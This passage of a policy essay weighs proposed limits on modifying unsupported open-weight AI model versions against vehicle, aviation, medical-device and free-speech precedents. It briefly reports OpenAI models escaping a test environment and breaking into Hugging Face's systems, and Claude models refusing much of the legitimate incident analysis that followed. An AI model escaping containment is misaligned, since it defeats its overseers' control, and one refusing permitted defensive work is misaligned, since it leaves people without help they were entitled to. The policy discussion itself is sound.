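Ordinary firms would be much more likely to obey. The company that drafts discharge letters wants to sell to hospitals, and a hospital can ask for the model's version, its end-of-support date and proof of both before signing a contract. A regulator could inspect a sample of products each year and fine companies that gave false answers. Large companies would probably comply even if inspections were rare. Small firms whose customers don't ask for such proof might not, and hobbyists would have little reason to fear an inspection.

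Compliance would prove only that a firm had used a permitted version. The discharge-letter model could pass the inspection even if fine-tuning had weakened its refusals. A rule about safeguards could be enforced through the same contracts, inspections and fines, and would be easier to check in one respect, because an inspector could send harmful requests to the finished product and see how it responded without having to establish which version it came from.

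## What would users, researchers and competitors lose?

If ordinary firms obey a version limit and criminals do not, the limit mostly burdens people who alter models for harmless reasons. Some could easily move to a supported version, but others need a particular old model or have built something on it that they cannot easily rebuild.

### Who alters old models

Researchers have the clearest need for older versions. The result of an experiment on a language model depends on the exact weights, so repeating it requires the same version and often the same modifications. For example, Hossain and colleagues tampered with 21 open-weight models to test their safeguards, and Han and Takahashi repaired derivatives of a 2024 Llama model. Under a strict version limit, no other laboratory could lawfully check these results once the developers stopped supporting those versions. Hosted models are a poor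 substitute because their providers retire them.

Firms that have thoroughly tested a product also have reason to keep the model it runs on. Nobody seems to have counted these firms, and the evidence about their reasons is mostly indirect. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers open models important for regulated work and for analysing sensitive data. On r/LocalLLaMA, the online forum that Lee and colleagues studied, one member complained that unannounced updates to a hosted model had broken their workflows. Another used a model in therapy and ran it locally to protect patients' privacy.

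Many forum members run models on their own computers to save money. One calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, excluding the price of the computer, compared with $400 from the cheapest online provider. Another estimated that an Apple machine would have to run at full capacity for six years to pay for itself compared with OpenAI's prices.

Volunteers also extend models that their makers do not develop further. When one community member published a fine-tuned model called WizardVicunaLM but could not afford to train larger versions, others donated computing power and trained them. Another volunteer started KoboldCpp, a separate version of a popular program for running models, because updates to the original kept breaking people's setups. Examples of a community repairing the weights of an abandoned model are harder to find.

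Nobody knows how many of the derivatives on Hugging Face people use, but an incident in July 2026 showed how useful one can be at short notice. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), Hugging Face first tried to investigate with Anthropic's Claude models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. Hugging Face then used Nvidia's compressed version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the model helped to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and that no sensitive data left the company.

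GLM-5.2 was about a month old at the time, so most version limits would have allowed the investigation. But Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 by October. If the law had counted only the newest release as supported, repeating the investigation on GLM-5.2 would have become unlawful within a few months.

Supporters of a limit can reply that most people would lose little. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research that describes users as nomads who move to each new model that beats the last one. Small models also improve quickly, so someone with an old graphics card can usually find a newer model that runs on it. This is a good reply for hobbyists who want the best model available. But a newer model doesn't help a researcher who needs the old weights, and it helps a firm only if its benefits exceed the cost of retesting the product.

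### Letting the developer decide

A version limit would also give developers a new power over other firms. Anyone could modify a version while it was supported, but the developer would decide when support ended. Ending support would make every other company's modifications of that version unlawful, and the developer would not have to show that anything was wrong with the model.

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights and sells access to the model on its own servers, while other hosting companies offer it for less. The full form of the rule binds everyone except the developer, so the developer could end support, wait for its rivals to withdraw the model, and keep selling it. It could also push customers towards a newer model whose weights it has not published.

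Developers have to weigh openness against revenue. Alibaba has published most of its Qwen models but kept Qwen 3 Max closed. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites Chinese media reports from January 2026 that Alibaba's technical staff wanted to release weights in full, while managers cared more about income from hosted access. The paper also quotes an interview in which Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, described the commercial logic of publishing weights: "You need to expand the cake first and then take a bite of it." A version limit would let developers take a much larger share of the market that publishing weights helps to create.

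Firms that expected this would invest less in the first place. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, describe a developer that chooses how open to make its model, on a scale from 0 (not released) to 1 (fully open). A second firm then decides how much to improve the model by fine-tuning. Improvement costs more when the model is less open, and each further gain costs more than the last. The second firm earns most by improving the model's performance by

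ω × (1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω) / 2,

where ω is openness, δ is the share of revenue the developer has negotiated for a closed model, and c is the cost of running the model relative to revenue. If δ is 0.5 and c is 0.1, the best improvement is 0.45 for a fully open model and 0.175 for a half-open one, a fall of about 61%.

Qiu and colleagues assume that the developer fixes the level of openness before the second firm spends anything. A version limit would let the developer attract modifiers with an open model and change the terms later. Their formula can be adapted to include this risk. If a firm expects to sell its derivative for one year instead of four, its revenue and running costs both fall to a quarter, and so does the improvement worth paying for, from 0.45 to about 0.11. These figures depend on simple assumptions, but a shorter sales period would reduce the improvement worth paying for even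 under different ones.

The main reply is that developers need a good reputation, because a company that ended support to hurt its rivals would find fewer people willing to build on its next model. Li also said that a Chinese company has to be open to be accepted in the American market at all. However, reputation restrains a developer only while it wants outsiders' help. In Qiu and colleagues' results, developers with stronger models tend to prefer keeping them closed, because they can charge for the models without anyone else's improvements. A company that has stopped publishing weights, or gone bankrupt, has even less reason to protect its reputation.

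### Repair after the maker has stopped

Right-to-repair campaigners argue that people who own a product should be able to fix it, or choose who fixes it, without the maker's permission. The "Freedom to Fix" memorandum applied this argument to vehicles. The argument also seems to fit open-weight models well, since outsiders have restored a model's refusals without the developer's help. Outside repair is also needed most after the developer stops maintaining a model, which is when a version limit would forbid it.

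US copyright law has dealt with a similar problem. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. Since 2015 these have included exemptions for repairing or lawfully modifying the software in cars and tractors, and for good-faith security research. The Librarian renewed both in October 2024.

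The exemptions remove only the copyright obstacle. An owner may break the software lock on an engine computer to repair it, but deleting the emission controls is still illegal tampering. Legislators could write a similar exception to a version limit, so that people could repair old models but would still have to follow rules against removing safeguards.

Another exemption from 2015 covers video games that must contact the publisher's server to run. If the publisher shuts the server down, owners may bypass the check and keep playing, which they were not allowed to do before. A version limit would instead take away a freedom that users already have.

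None of these exemptions would protect someone who altered an unsupported model in breach of a version limit. Ordinary open-weight models have no digital lock to break, so the new statute, not copyright law, would prohibit the change. The exemptions are also a limited precedent for AI research, because in 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused one for researchers who wanted to test generative AI systems for bias and other faults. The Copyright Office had concluded that the researchers' main obstacles were the providers' terms of use and the risk of losing their accounts, which an exemption would not change.

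The repair argument is weaker when people modify a model for reasons other than fixing it, though they can still claim a freedom to modify. Someone who fine-tunes an old image generator for a new purpose is making a new product. Some forum members in Lee and colleagues' study wanted models with no safeguards at all, for horror stories or erotic role-play, and one compared a heavily restricted model to "a dull knife that can't cut".

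### Three ways to soften the limit

A legislature could require developers to support each version for a minimum period, so that buyers would know how long a derivative would stay lawful. California's Right to Repair Act of 2023 does something similar for electronics. Makers of most devices that cost $100 or more must supply parts, tools and repair instructions for seven years after they make the last unit. For models, a long period could discourage publication. A university that releases a model with a research paper has no team to answer reports for five years, and it might keep the weights private to avoid the duty. Limiting the duty to commercial developers would avoid this, but the law would then need another rule for when people could modify the university's model.

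The law could also let someone else take over maintenance when a developer ends support. If Google stopped supporting Gemma 3, a company, foundation or group of volunteers could register as its new maintainer, and the version would remain lawful for as long as they answered reports and published fixes. This would largely remove the developer's power to end modification. Permissive licences already allow a successor to take over. For models under stricter licences, the statute would have to require developers who end support to allow one.

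Handing a model over to a new maintainer also carries risks. In 2024 a programmer discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. The person who hid it had become a maintainer after spending about two years earning the trust of the volunteer who ran the project. A regulator would need to check who a new maintainer was and whether they could repair a model. Small projects might find these checks as burdensome as the original rule.

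The third option is an exception for research and repair. It would work better if it covered certain activities and not only certain institutions, because volunteers do some of the work. It could let anyone alter an unsupported version on their own computer, share the result with others who want to check it, and publish repairs. Offering the altered model to the public as a product would still require a maintainer. The danger is that people would call every modification research. A limit on commercial use would prevent most businesses from doing this, but it would not stop someone from publishing a harmful derivative for free.

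With all three remedies in place, the rule would mostly require someone to take responsibility for an old model before selling it. Researchers would avoid most of their losses, and a version limit would differ much less from a duty of maintenance.

### The dispute after Kimi K3

The costs of restricting open-weight models became a subject of public debate in July 2026. On 16 July, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which performed nearly as well as the best American models. Within a week, US officials had accused Moonshot of distillation (training a model on another model's output), and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said sanctions were "on the table". Uren doubts that distillation explains the model's strength, and notes that OpenAI's Dean Ball doubted it too.

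On 24 July a group of technology companies led by Nvidia replied with an open letter, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 200 companies and organisations have signed it, including Meta, Amazon, IBM and Hugging Face. The signatories argue that open weights let hospitals, schools and small firms use advanced AI without "paying frontier-model prices for every task", and keep customers from depending on a single provider. They also argue that outsiders can find and repair more flaws when they can examine a model.

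The signatories concede that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse", which is the strongest argument for some restriction. They answer that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to base protections on "real and demonstrated harms".

OpenAI and Google were not among the first signatories but joined within days. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that this left Anthropic as the only leading American developer not to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded on Anthropic's website on 27 July that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed with the signatories that open weights help competition and give customers more control.

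Amodei argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse "because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". The same reasoning counts against limiting which model versions third parties may modify or redeploy, since that would also restrain mainly legitimate businesses. Instead of a ban, Amodei proposed tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

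In Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), Mike Masnick accused Anthropic of wanting to outlaw whatever makes open-weight models useful. He pointed out that the company has never released one, and called its complaints about distillation "rich" from an industry that trained its own models on whatever it could find. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported a warning from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, that closer scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, in which established companies use safety rules to keep out competitors.

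Both sides have commercial motives. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open ones, and many other signatories host open models. Asking whether a particular rule would favour established firms is more useful than comparing motives. A safety test only for very capable models would not affect a start-up with a small model. A version limit would affect small firms directly, because they are most likely to build on someone else's old model and least able to move to a new one.

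### Beijing's proposed tiers

The Chinese government has encouraged open-weight models, partly because anyone who holds the weights can run a model offline on secret data and no foreign provider can cut them off. Cheung and Wang report that it is nevertheless moving towards "tiered governance". At a meeting convened by China's highest court in May 2026, the law professor Chen Bing proposed three tiers:

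- Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to file a notice with the authorities.
- Advanced technology would need a security assessment and would face export controls.
- Core technology that affects national security would normally stay closed, or be opened only within strict limits.

The Ministry of Commerce has discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. As of mid-August, the proposed tiers had not reached legislation.

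These tiers depend on a model's capability and sensitivity, so they would restrict the newest models first. They could also make a version limit in another country more harmful. If Beijing stopped Moonshot from publishing a successor to Kimi K3, people abroad would have reason to keep improving the weights they already had. If Moonshot then ended support for K3, a version limit would bar American and European firms from doing so. A foreign government could therefore make it illegal to modify the model in the United States by telling one of its own companies to stop issuing fixes.

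### Is lost openness sometimes a fair price?

Some losses may be worth accepting if a model is dangerous enough. Amodei gives the example of a sufficiently capable model that might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. If a downloadable model could give an amateur that ability, the harm could far exceed the value of cheaper software or repeatable experiments.

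The signatories' claim that openness helps defenders is better supported in computer security than in biology. The Hugging Face investigation is a real example, but it shows only that defenders sometimes need a model without strict refusals. A provider could also offer such a model to approved customers. In biology, a hospital with the same model as an attacker still has no vaccine. The balance between helping defenders and helping attackers could therefore differ between fields, and Amodei wants to settle the matter case by case, using tests before release.

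This argument supports restricting models above some level of capability, and the restrictions would have to apply before anyone published the weights. It gives much less support to a version limit, which would still let third parties modify the newest and most capable open-weight models. A version limit would hurt the researchers and small firms who rely on old models, while doing little to make the public safer.

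### Are weights speech?

In the United States, opponents of a version limit could also argue that it violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. No court seems to have decided whether model weights count as speech, and legal scholars disagree.

The closest cases concern computer code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the State Department required him to get a licence. A federal appeals court sided with Bernstein because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The court said it was not ruling on object code, the ones and zeros that only a machine reads. It later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled, so the ruling is not binding, though other courts have followed its reasoning.

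Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights resemble object code because they control what a computer does and even an expert cannot understand them by reading billions of numbers. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reach the same conclusion, though they expect courts to protect the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss.

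Paradis (2024) argues in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* that language models are protected speech. A model encodes a large collection of human writing chosen by its developers, and the Supreme Court protects people who select and arrange other people's speech, as newspaper editors do. The selection expresses a point of view, since a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. Paradis adds that although people can't read a model's weights, they can't read the marks on a compact disc either, and the music on it is still protected.

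A disc reproduces a particular song, but a model can produce endless text that nobody chose, which weakens the comparison between them. Paradis still has a good case for some modifications. A person who fine-tunes a model on one political movement's writings and publishes it to spread those ideas is plausibly expressing something. Rozenshtein also accepts that a limit on weights could violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all, much as a ban on selling a video game would, but replies that most people use hosted models and don't need the weights. That doesn't help someone whose model exists only as a downloaded file.

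A related dispute is whether the Constitution protects the text that models produce. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that it does because Americans have a right to receive information from any source. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Tsesis on Algorithmic Models and the Freedom of Speech* (2026), Alexander Tsesis argues that machines lack the intentions and consciousness of human speakers, and that this difference matters to whether their output is protected. Even if Barthold is right, people could still produce the same text with a supported model under a version limit.

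### What a court would ask

If weights are speech, the outcome depends on how strictly a court examines the law. Courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content, so the government must show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule, and it seldom succeeds. Laws that apply regardless of content face intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a reasonable fit between the rule and its purpose. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, which Rozenshtein wrote with Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, argues that limits on releasing models capable of causing mass casualties should pass intermediate scrutiny.

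A version limit would probably count as content-neutral, since it depends on whether the developer supports a model and not on the content of the model's output. The government would still have to show that the rule fits its purpose. Opponents would point out that some unsupported models refuse harmful requests better than their successors, and that the most dangerous open-weight models are usually new. A rule limited to models with a demonstrated flaw would be much easier to defend.

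Any scheme in which people need permission before publishing raises a further problem. Mark and Scher explain that when a licensing system restricts protected speech, courts require four safeguards:

- The law must set clear standards for granting or refusing permission.
- Officials must decide promptly.
- The applicant must be able to take a refusal to court.
- The government must prove that refusal is justified, instead of leaving the applicant to prove that publication is safe.

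Courts relax these requirements for content-neutral rules. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, still recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme for weights, because nobody knows how courts will classify weights. This seems sensible, since the safeguards would protect people who modify models from arbitrary decisions even if courts decided that weights are not speech.

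A simple version limit would fail on all four points, because a private company would decide which versions remained lawful. Google could end support for any reason, and anyone modifying its models would have no standard to appeal to and no official decision to challenge. Courts have long distrusted laws that give companies such power over their competitors. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set working hours and wages for the rest.

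The handover remedy could meet the four requirements if a public agency ran it. The agency would publish its criteria for accepting a new maintainer, decide within a fixed time, and give reasons that a court could review. To refuse, it would have to show why the model would be unsafe under that maintainer. Mark and Scher warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. A year's wait could leave the company that drafts discharge letters without a lawful product for that time, unless the law let it keep offering the product until the agency decided.

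## How far does the vehicle comparison hold, and which rule does it support?

Vehicle law doesn't depend on whether the manufacturer still supports a car, so it is a poor precedent for a version limit. It could be a good one for a rule against removing a model's safeguards, depending on how closely AI regulators can match five things that vehicle regulators rely on: an approved design, a way to measure harm, controls that an inspector can check, a physical object that someone has to sell or install, and a machine that ages in known ways.

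### An approved original state

A mechanic can check whether a repair is lawful by comparing the result with the vehicle's certified configuration. A model also has an exact original, which a file hash identifies, but usually no authority has examined that original and accepted it as safe enough. If a modified version refuses 80% of harmful requests, a regulator usually cannot compare that rate with an official figure for the original.

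The vehicle comparison holds only if someone keeps a record of each version's approved safety state. The record could contain the version's hash, the filters and settings used in testing, the test results, and how far a derivative may fall below those results. Williams and colleagues discuss a similar document called a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. A modifier might only have to show that the derivative stays within the limits of the original developer's safety case. The MONITOR Act's requirement of approval before release could create such a record for the most advanced models.

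The record should cover safety but not other kinds of performance. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) goes further with medical devices. FDA's *Remanufacturing of Medical Devices* (2024) treats anyone who significantly changes a device's performance, safety specifications or intended use as a remanufacturer, with the duties of a manufacturer. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2024), a webinar on these rules, gives the example of a repairer who replaces an endoscope's cracked lens with a better one from another model by the same maker. This is probably remanufacturing, even though the images may improve. Nearly all fine-tuning would count as remanufacturing by that standard, because people fine-tune a model to change its performance. EPA's approach suits models better, since it allows a more powerful engine if emissions stay within the limits.

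### A measurable standard for harm

EPA (2020) could express the harm from altered diesel pickups in tons of nitrogen oxides. The standards are also fairly stable. Guillén and Anchondo (2026) reported in *EPA taps brakes on Biden-era truck pollution rule* that EPA left the numerical standards in place when it proposed loosening a truck pollution rule in July 2026.

Harm from a model has no such unit. A refusal rate measures how the model answers a set of test questions, while the harm depends on who asks and what they do with the answer. The rate also varies with the subject of the questions and with the person or software judging the answers.

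FDA has faced a similar difficulty with software. It gives repairers a flowchart for judging changes to a device's parts, but tells them not to use it for software, partly because traditional statistics can't determine the probability that software will fail. Instead, it treats many software changes as likely remanufacturing and lists the exceptions. *Remanufacturing of Medical Devices* (Wilder, 2024) includes among these exceptions installing the manufacturer's updates and returning software to a previous configuration. A version limit would often forbid the equivalent of that last change, which is going back to an older model when a newer one has caused problems.

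A law could still set a usable standard for models. It would need a separate limit for each kind of harm, as vehicle law has for each pollutant. Each limit would have to specify the test questions, how to judge the answers, how many times to run the test, and how far a modified model's results may drop from those of the approved version. Some of the questions would have to stay secret. Otherwise a modifier could train a model to refuse those questions and answer all others, which is close to what Volkswagen did with its cars. Such a test would measure small differences badly, but it could probably detect deliberate removal of safeguards, which had a large effect on every model that Hossain and colleagues tampered with.

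### A control that an inspector can check

An inspector can see that a truck has no exhaust filter, and some safeguards on models are almost as easy to check. For example, a generated image either carries a label or doesn't, which helps to explain why California's labelling law so closely resembles the ban on tampering.

Refusals are harder to inspect because no separate part of the model produces them. The inspector can only send requests and count how many the model answers. This may be enough for a hosted service, especially if the inspector poses as an ordinary customer. But the owner of a downloaded model can pass the test with its filter running and then switch the filter off.

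Vehicles have on-board diagnostics to detect changes between inspections. The equivalent for a model would be a tamper-resistant log of which weights were loaded and whether the filters were on. A hospital or hosting company could keep one. EPA can punish someone for disabling a vehicle's diagnostics without proving further harm, and the law could treat disabling the log the same way. But someone who runs a model at home controls the log as well as the model, so the comparison holds fairly well for services and mostly fails for private copies.

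### An object that someone must sell or install

The EPA could focus on sellers because every altered truck needed its own parts and its own locked copy of a delete tune. Someone who gives away a model without safeguards has no reason to lock it, and one upload can supply everyone who wants a copy.

Stout argues that firms providing access to models may be able to prevent misuse more cheaply than anyone else. Stout makes this point in arguing against bans on open models, but it also helps supporters of regulation decide whom to regulate. Like truck parts, a service that runs on a model has a seller whom the law could regulate.

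The vehicle comparison would extend to freely downloadable models only if ordinary computers blocked unregistered model weights from running. That would require new chips in most of the world's computers and intrude on private life far more than any rule about vehicle exhausts.

### Ageing

A truck's catalyst becomes less effective with use, and its filters can crack or clog, but a model's weights do not wear out. With the same weights and settings, the model will behave in ten years as it does today, although attackers will know more ways to exploit it, its serving software may have unrepaired bugs, and its facts will be out of date.

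Modern cars are a closer comparison because they also depend on software that the manufacturer may stop updating. A column in the trade magazine Automotive Fleet considers what Tesla will owe the owners of its Model S and Model X, which it plans to discontinue. In the United States, manufacturers must recall cars with unsafe software defects, even after the warranty has ended. But no U.S. law requires them to support the software for the life of the car. The column puts a vehicle's average life at 11 years, longer than the ten years Microsoft supported Windows 10, so many cars could outlive their software support.

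Owners of older vehicles may keep driving and modifying them. Manufacturers must still deal with dangerous defects, and EPA applies the ban on tampering for a vehicle's whole life. If models followed this pattern, a developer would remain responsible for serious flaws in old versions, and nobody would be allowed to remove the safeguards from any version, however old.

Age alone would justify a limit if old versions became steadily more dangerous in ways inspection could not reliably detect, as happens with aircraft.

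### Aircraft: a precedent with a real age limit

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves each aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. Other companies may then modify the aircraft, but under the eCFR's *Supplemental Type Certificates*, anyone who makes a major change to a design whose certificate someone else holds must apply for their own certificate and show that the altered aircraft meets the applicable requirements. These sections set no conditions based on the design's age or whether its maker still supports it.

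Williams and colleagues give the example of a company that adds winglets, the upturned tips that save fuel, to an existing airliner. The company has to show how the winglets affect the whole aircraft, because a sound part can still make an aircraft unsafe. Minor changes receive less scrutiny, and a very extensive redesign may need a new type certificate. Under a similar rule for AI models, a modifier would have to test the complete derivative, including its refusals, even if they meant only to improve its medical vocabulary.

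Aviation also has a system for repairing known flaws. When the FAA finds an unsafe condition that probably affects other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive ordering inspections or repairs. Operators break the law each time they fly without complying. According to the eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, a directive still applies to an aircraft that someone has altered in the affected area. If the alteration makes the official repair impossible, the operator must ask the FAA to approve another method. Anyone may propose an alternative, provided it is safe enough.

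Directives would suit derivatives well. If a regulator found that one version of a model obeyed commands hidden in documents, a directive would bind everyone offering a service based on that version or its derivatives, whatever changes they had made. A company could propose its own repair and show that it worked. The regulator would have to show a flaw before ordering anything, whereas a version limit takes effect as soon as the developer ends support.

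The true age limit concerns metal fatigue. Every flight pressurises and depressurises an airliner's cabin, and over the years this opens tiny cracks in the structure. These can be too small for inspectors to find reliably, but then join up and grow so quickly that the structure fails before the next inspection. The FAA's *Aging Airplane Program* (2010) therefore requires a "limit of validity" for large airliners, which is the number of flights or flying hours up to which tests and analysis show that widespread cracking is unlikely. An airline may not fly an aircraft beyond its limit unless the FAA has approved a higher one.

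This is a weaker precedent for a version limit than it first appears, because the aircraft limit depends on evidence about the aircraft, and the manufacturer cannot end an aircraft's life by withdrawing support. The regulations also supply default limits for airlines to use. Anyone, not only the manufacturer, may seek to extend a limit by producing the same kind of evidence that supported the first one. For designs that already existed, the rule covers only jets and turboprops above 75,000 pounds in airline service. The FAA expected it to force only one aircraft into retirement over 20 years.

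The rule also limits flying, not modification. After objections, FAA dropped a proposal to make manufacturers assess most repairs and alterations for this kind of cracking. However, according to FAA's *Establishing and Implementing Limit of Validity to Prevent Widespread Fatigue Damage* (2011), an applicant for a significant design change must meet the latest version of the fatigue rule, so an old aircraft can lose the benefit of its old standard.

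The FAA writes of an aircraft that with proper maintenance "theoretically you could operate it indefinitely", but engineers know what maintenance it needs only as far as their tests and experience reach. Similarly, a model's weights don't wear out, but a safety test from 2024 covers only the attacks people knew about in 2024. A new test can update that evidence without changing the model version. Aviation therefore supports an expiry date for safety tests much better than one for models.

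### Three acts under four tests

Suppose three parties use a developer's open-weight models. The developer has stopped supporting version 1 but still supports version 3, which is much more capable.

- A hospital fine-tunes version 1 to sort patient records and fill in missing fields, and runs it on its own machines.
- A hobbyist strips the safeguards from version 3 and uploads the result for anyone to download.
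- A firm hosts version 1, unaltered, for paying customers.

A legislature could use any of four tests. A version test forbids modifying or redeploying unsupported versions. A removed-safeguard test forbids knowingly disabling a safeguard without an equivalent replacement. A capability test requires approval before anyone publishes a derivative of a model above a certain capability level, which version 3 exceeds and version 1 does not. A use test bans harmful uses and requires safety checks for high-stakes ones. Handling patient records could reasonably count as high-stakes, since a wrong entry in an allergy list can injure someone.

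| Test | Hospital fine-tunes version 1 | Hobbyist strips version 3 | Firm hosts version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Removed safeguard | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Capability | Permitted | Forbidden without approval | Permitted |
| Use | Permitted after checks | Permitted until someone puts it to a banned use | Permitted, with checks for high-stakes customers |

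The version test permits the hobbyist's act, which is probably the riskiest, and forbids the other two. Strangers can download the hobbyist's model, which is capable and no longer refuses to help with an attack, and nobody can withdraw it. The hospital's model is weaker, only staff can use it, and the hospital can switch it off. Fine-tuning may have damaged its refusals, but a staff member who wants help with a crime could find a better tool elsewhere. A wrong entry in a record is a more likely danger, and the hospital can check samples for such errors.

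Similarly, the hosting firm has controls that the hobbyist has given up. Version 1 may have known weaknesses, but it still has its safeguards, and the firm can add a filter, watch for abuse and close accounts.

The version test could even make the hospital less safe. The hospital would stop breaking the law if it replaced its tested copy of version 1 with the hobbyist's derivative of version 3.

The result would be different if version 1 had a serious flaw, such as making up drug doses, that the developer had fixed in version 3. The version test would then rightly stop the hospital and the firm from carrying on as before. An order modelled on an airworthiness directive would also apply to them, but it would let the hospital keep version 1 if the hospital could show that it had fixed the flaw.

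The other tests also give wrong results in some cases. The capability test would let the hobbyist through if version 3 were slightly below the threshold. If version 3 were above it, someone who had harmlessly taught the model to write poetry would have to apply for approval. The use test does little about the hobbyist, who may have no particular use in mind. The removed-safeguard test could catch a researcher who disables refusals to study them, and it would miss a hospital that weakened them by accident.

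Williams and colleagues' proposal deals with part of that last problem. It would apply to those who modify models that the law already regulates. They would have to register if they knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards, or if they had other reasons to believe that their changes could have created an unacceptable risk, for example because the original developer had warned against them. Anyone required to register would also have to show that the risk was still acceptable or that they had taken measures to reduce it. The hobbyist would clearly have to register, but the hospital would have to only if the law regulated version 1 and the hospital had reason to expect such a risk.

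Their paper also lists four qualities of a good test: it should be a good proxy for risk, easy to measure, hard to game and not too broad. The version test is easy to apply to a model whose origin is known, if there is a public list of supported versions. It does badly on the other three, because the riskiest act passes, two less risky ones fail, and a developer can change the result by editing the list. The paper considers 15 possible criteria for choosing which modifiers to regulate, including computing power, cost and the type of data, but not a version's age or the developer's support.

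### The strongest version limit

A supporter could answer that the example is an objection only to a crude rule. A better rule would exempt hobbyists and researchers and apply only where people rely on a model for something important. It might bar organisations from running or selling a service based on an unsupported version in a listed high-stakes setting, such as health care, unless a named maintainer looks after the version or derivative in use. The maintainer would have to answer reports, repair flaws and repeat the safety tests at fixed intervals. The hospital itself could be the maintainer.

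This rule avoids most of the problems with the vehicle comparison. It covers services, which have a seller or an operator, but not private copies that nobody can trace. It also borrows the best features of the aviation limit, which applies mainly to large commercial aircraft and which anyone with evidence may extend.

It also has some support in Williams and colleagues' paper, which suggests voluntary guidance telling modifiers to choose only models whose developers accept incident reports. The reason for that advice applies to the hospital too, so someone else should take over answering reports if the developer of version 1 stops.

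Under the stronger rule, the hospital could keep its derivative if it appointed a maintainer and paid for regular tests. This is reasonable, though a small clinic might need to share a maintainer with others. The firm could go on hosting version 1 for a company that makes games. If it also served clinics, it would need a maintainer for that part of its business and would have to ask customers what they used the model for. The hobbyist could still strip the safeguards from version 3 and publish it, so even the strongest version limit needs a separate rule against removing safeguards.

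A fourth case shows a deeper weakness in the rule. Suppose a second hospital fine-tunes version 3, the supported version, and never tests the result. The fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals and made it more likely to invent entries in patients' records. The developer's support for version 3 does not correct this. Yet the rule would require only the first hospital, which tested its model carefully, to appoint a maintainer.

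The obvious fix is to require a maintainer for every model that an organisation runs in a high-stakes setting, whichever version it came from. Both hospitals would then have the same duty. The end of support would still be a useful date, because the original developer stops helping then and the maintainer has to show that it can manage alone. This would replace the version limit with a duty of maintenance. A separate ban on removing safeguards would deal with the hobbyist, and vehicle law supports that ban more directly than the duty of maintenance.
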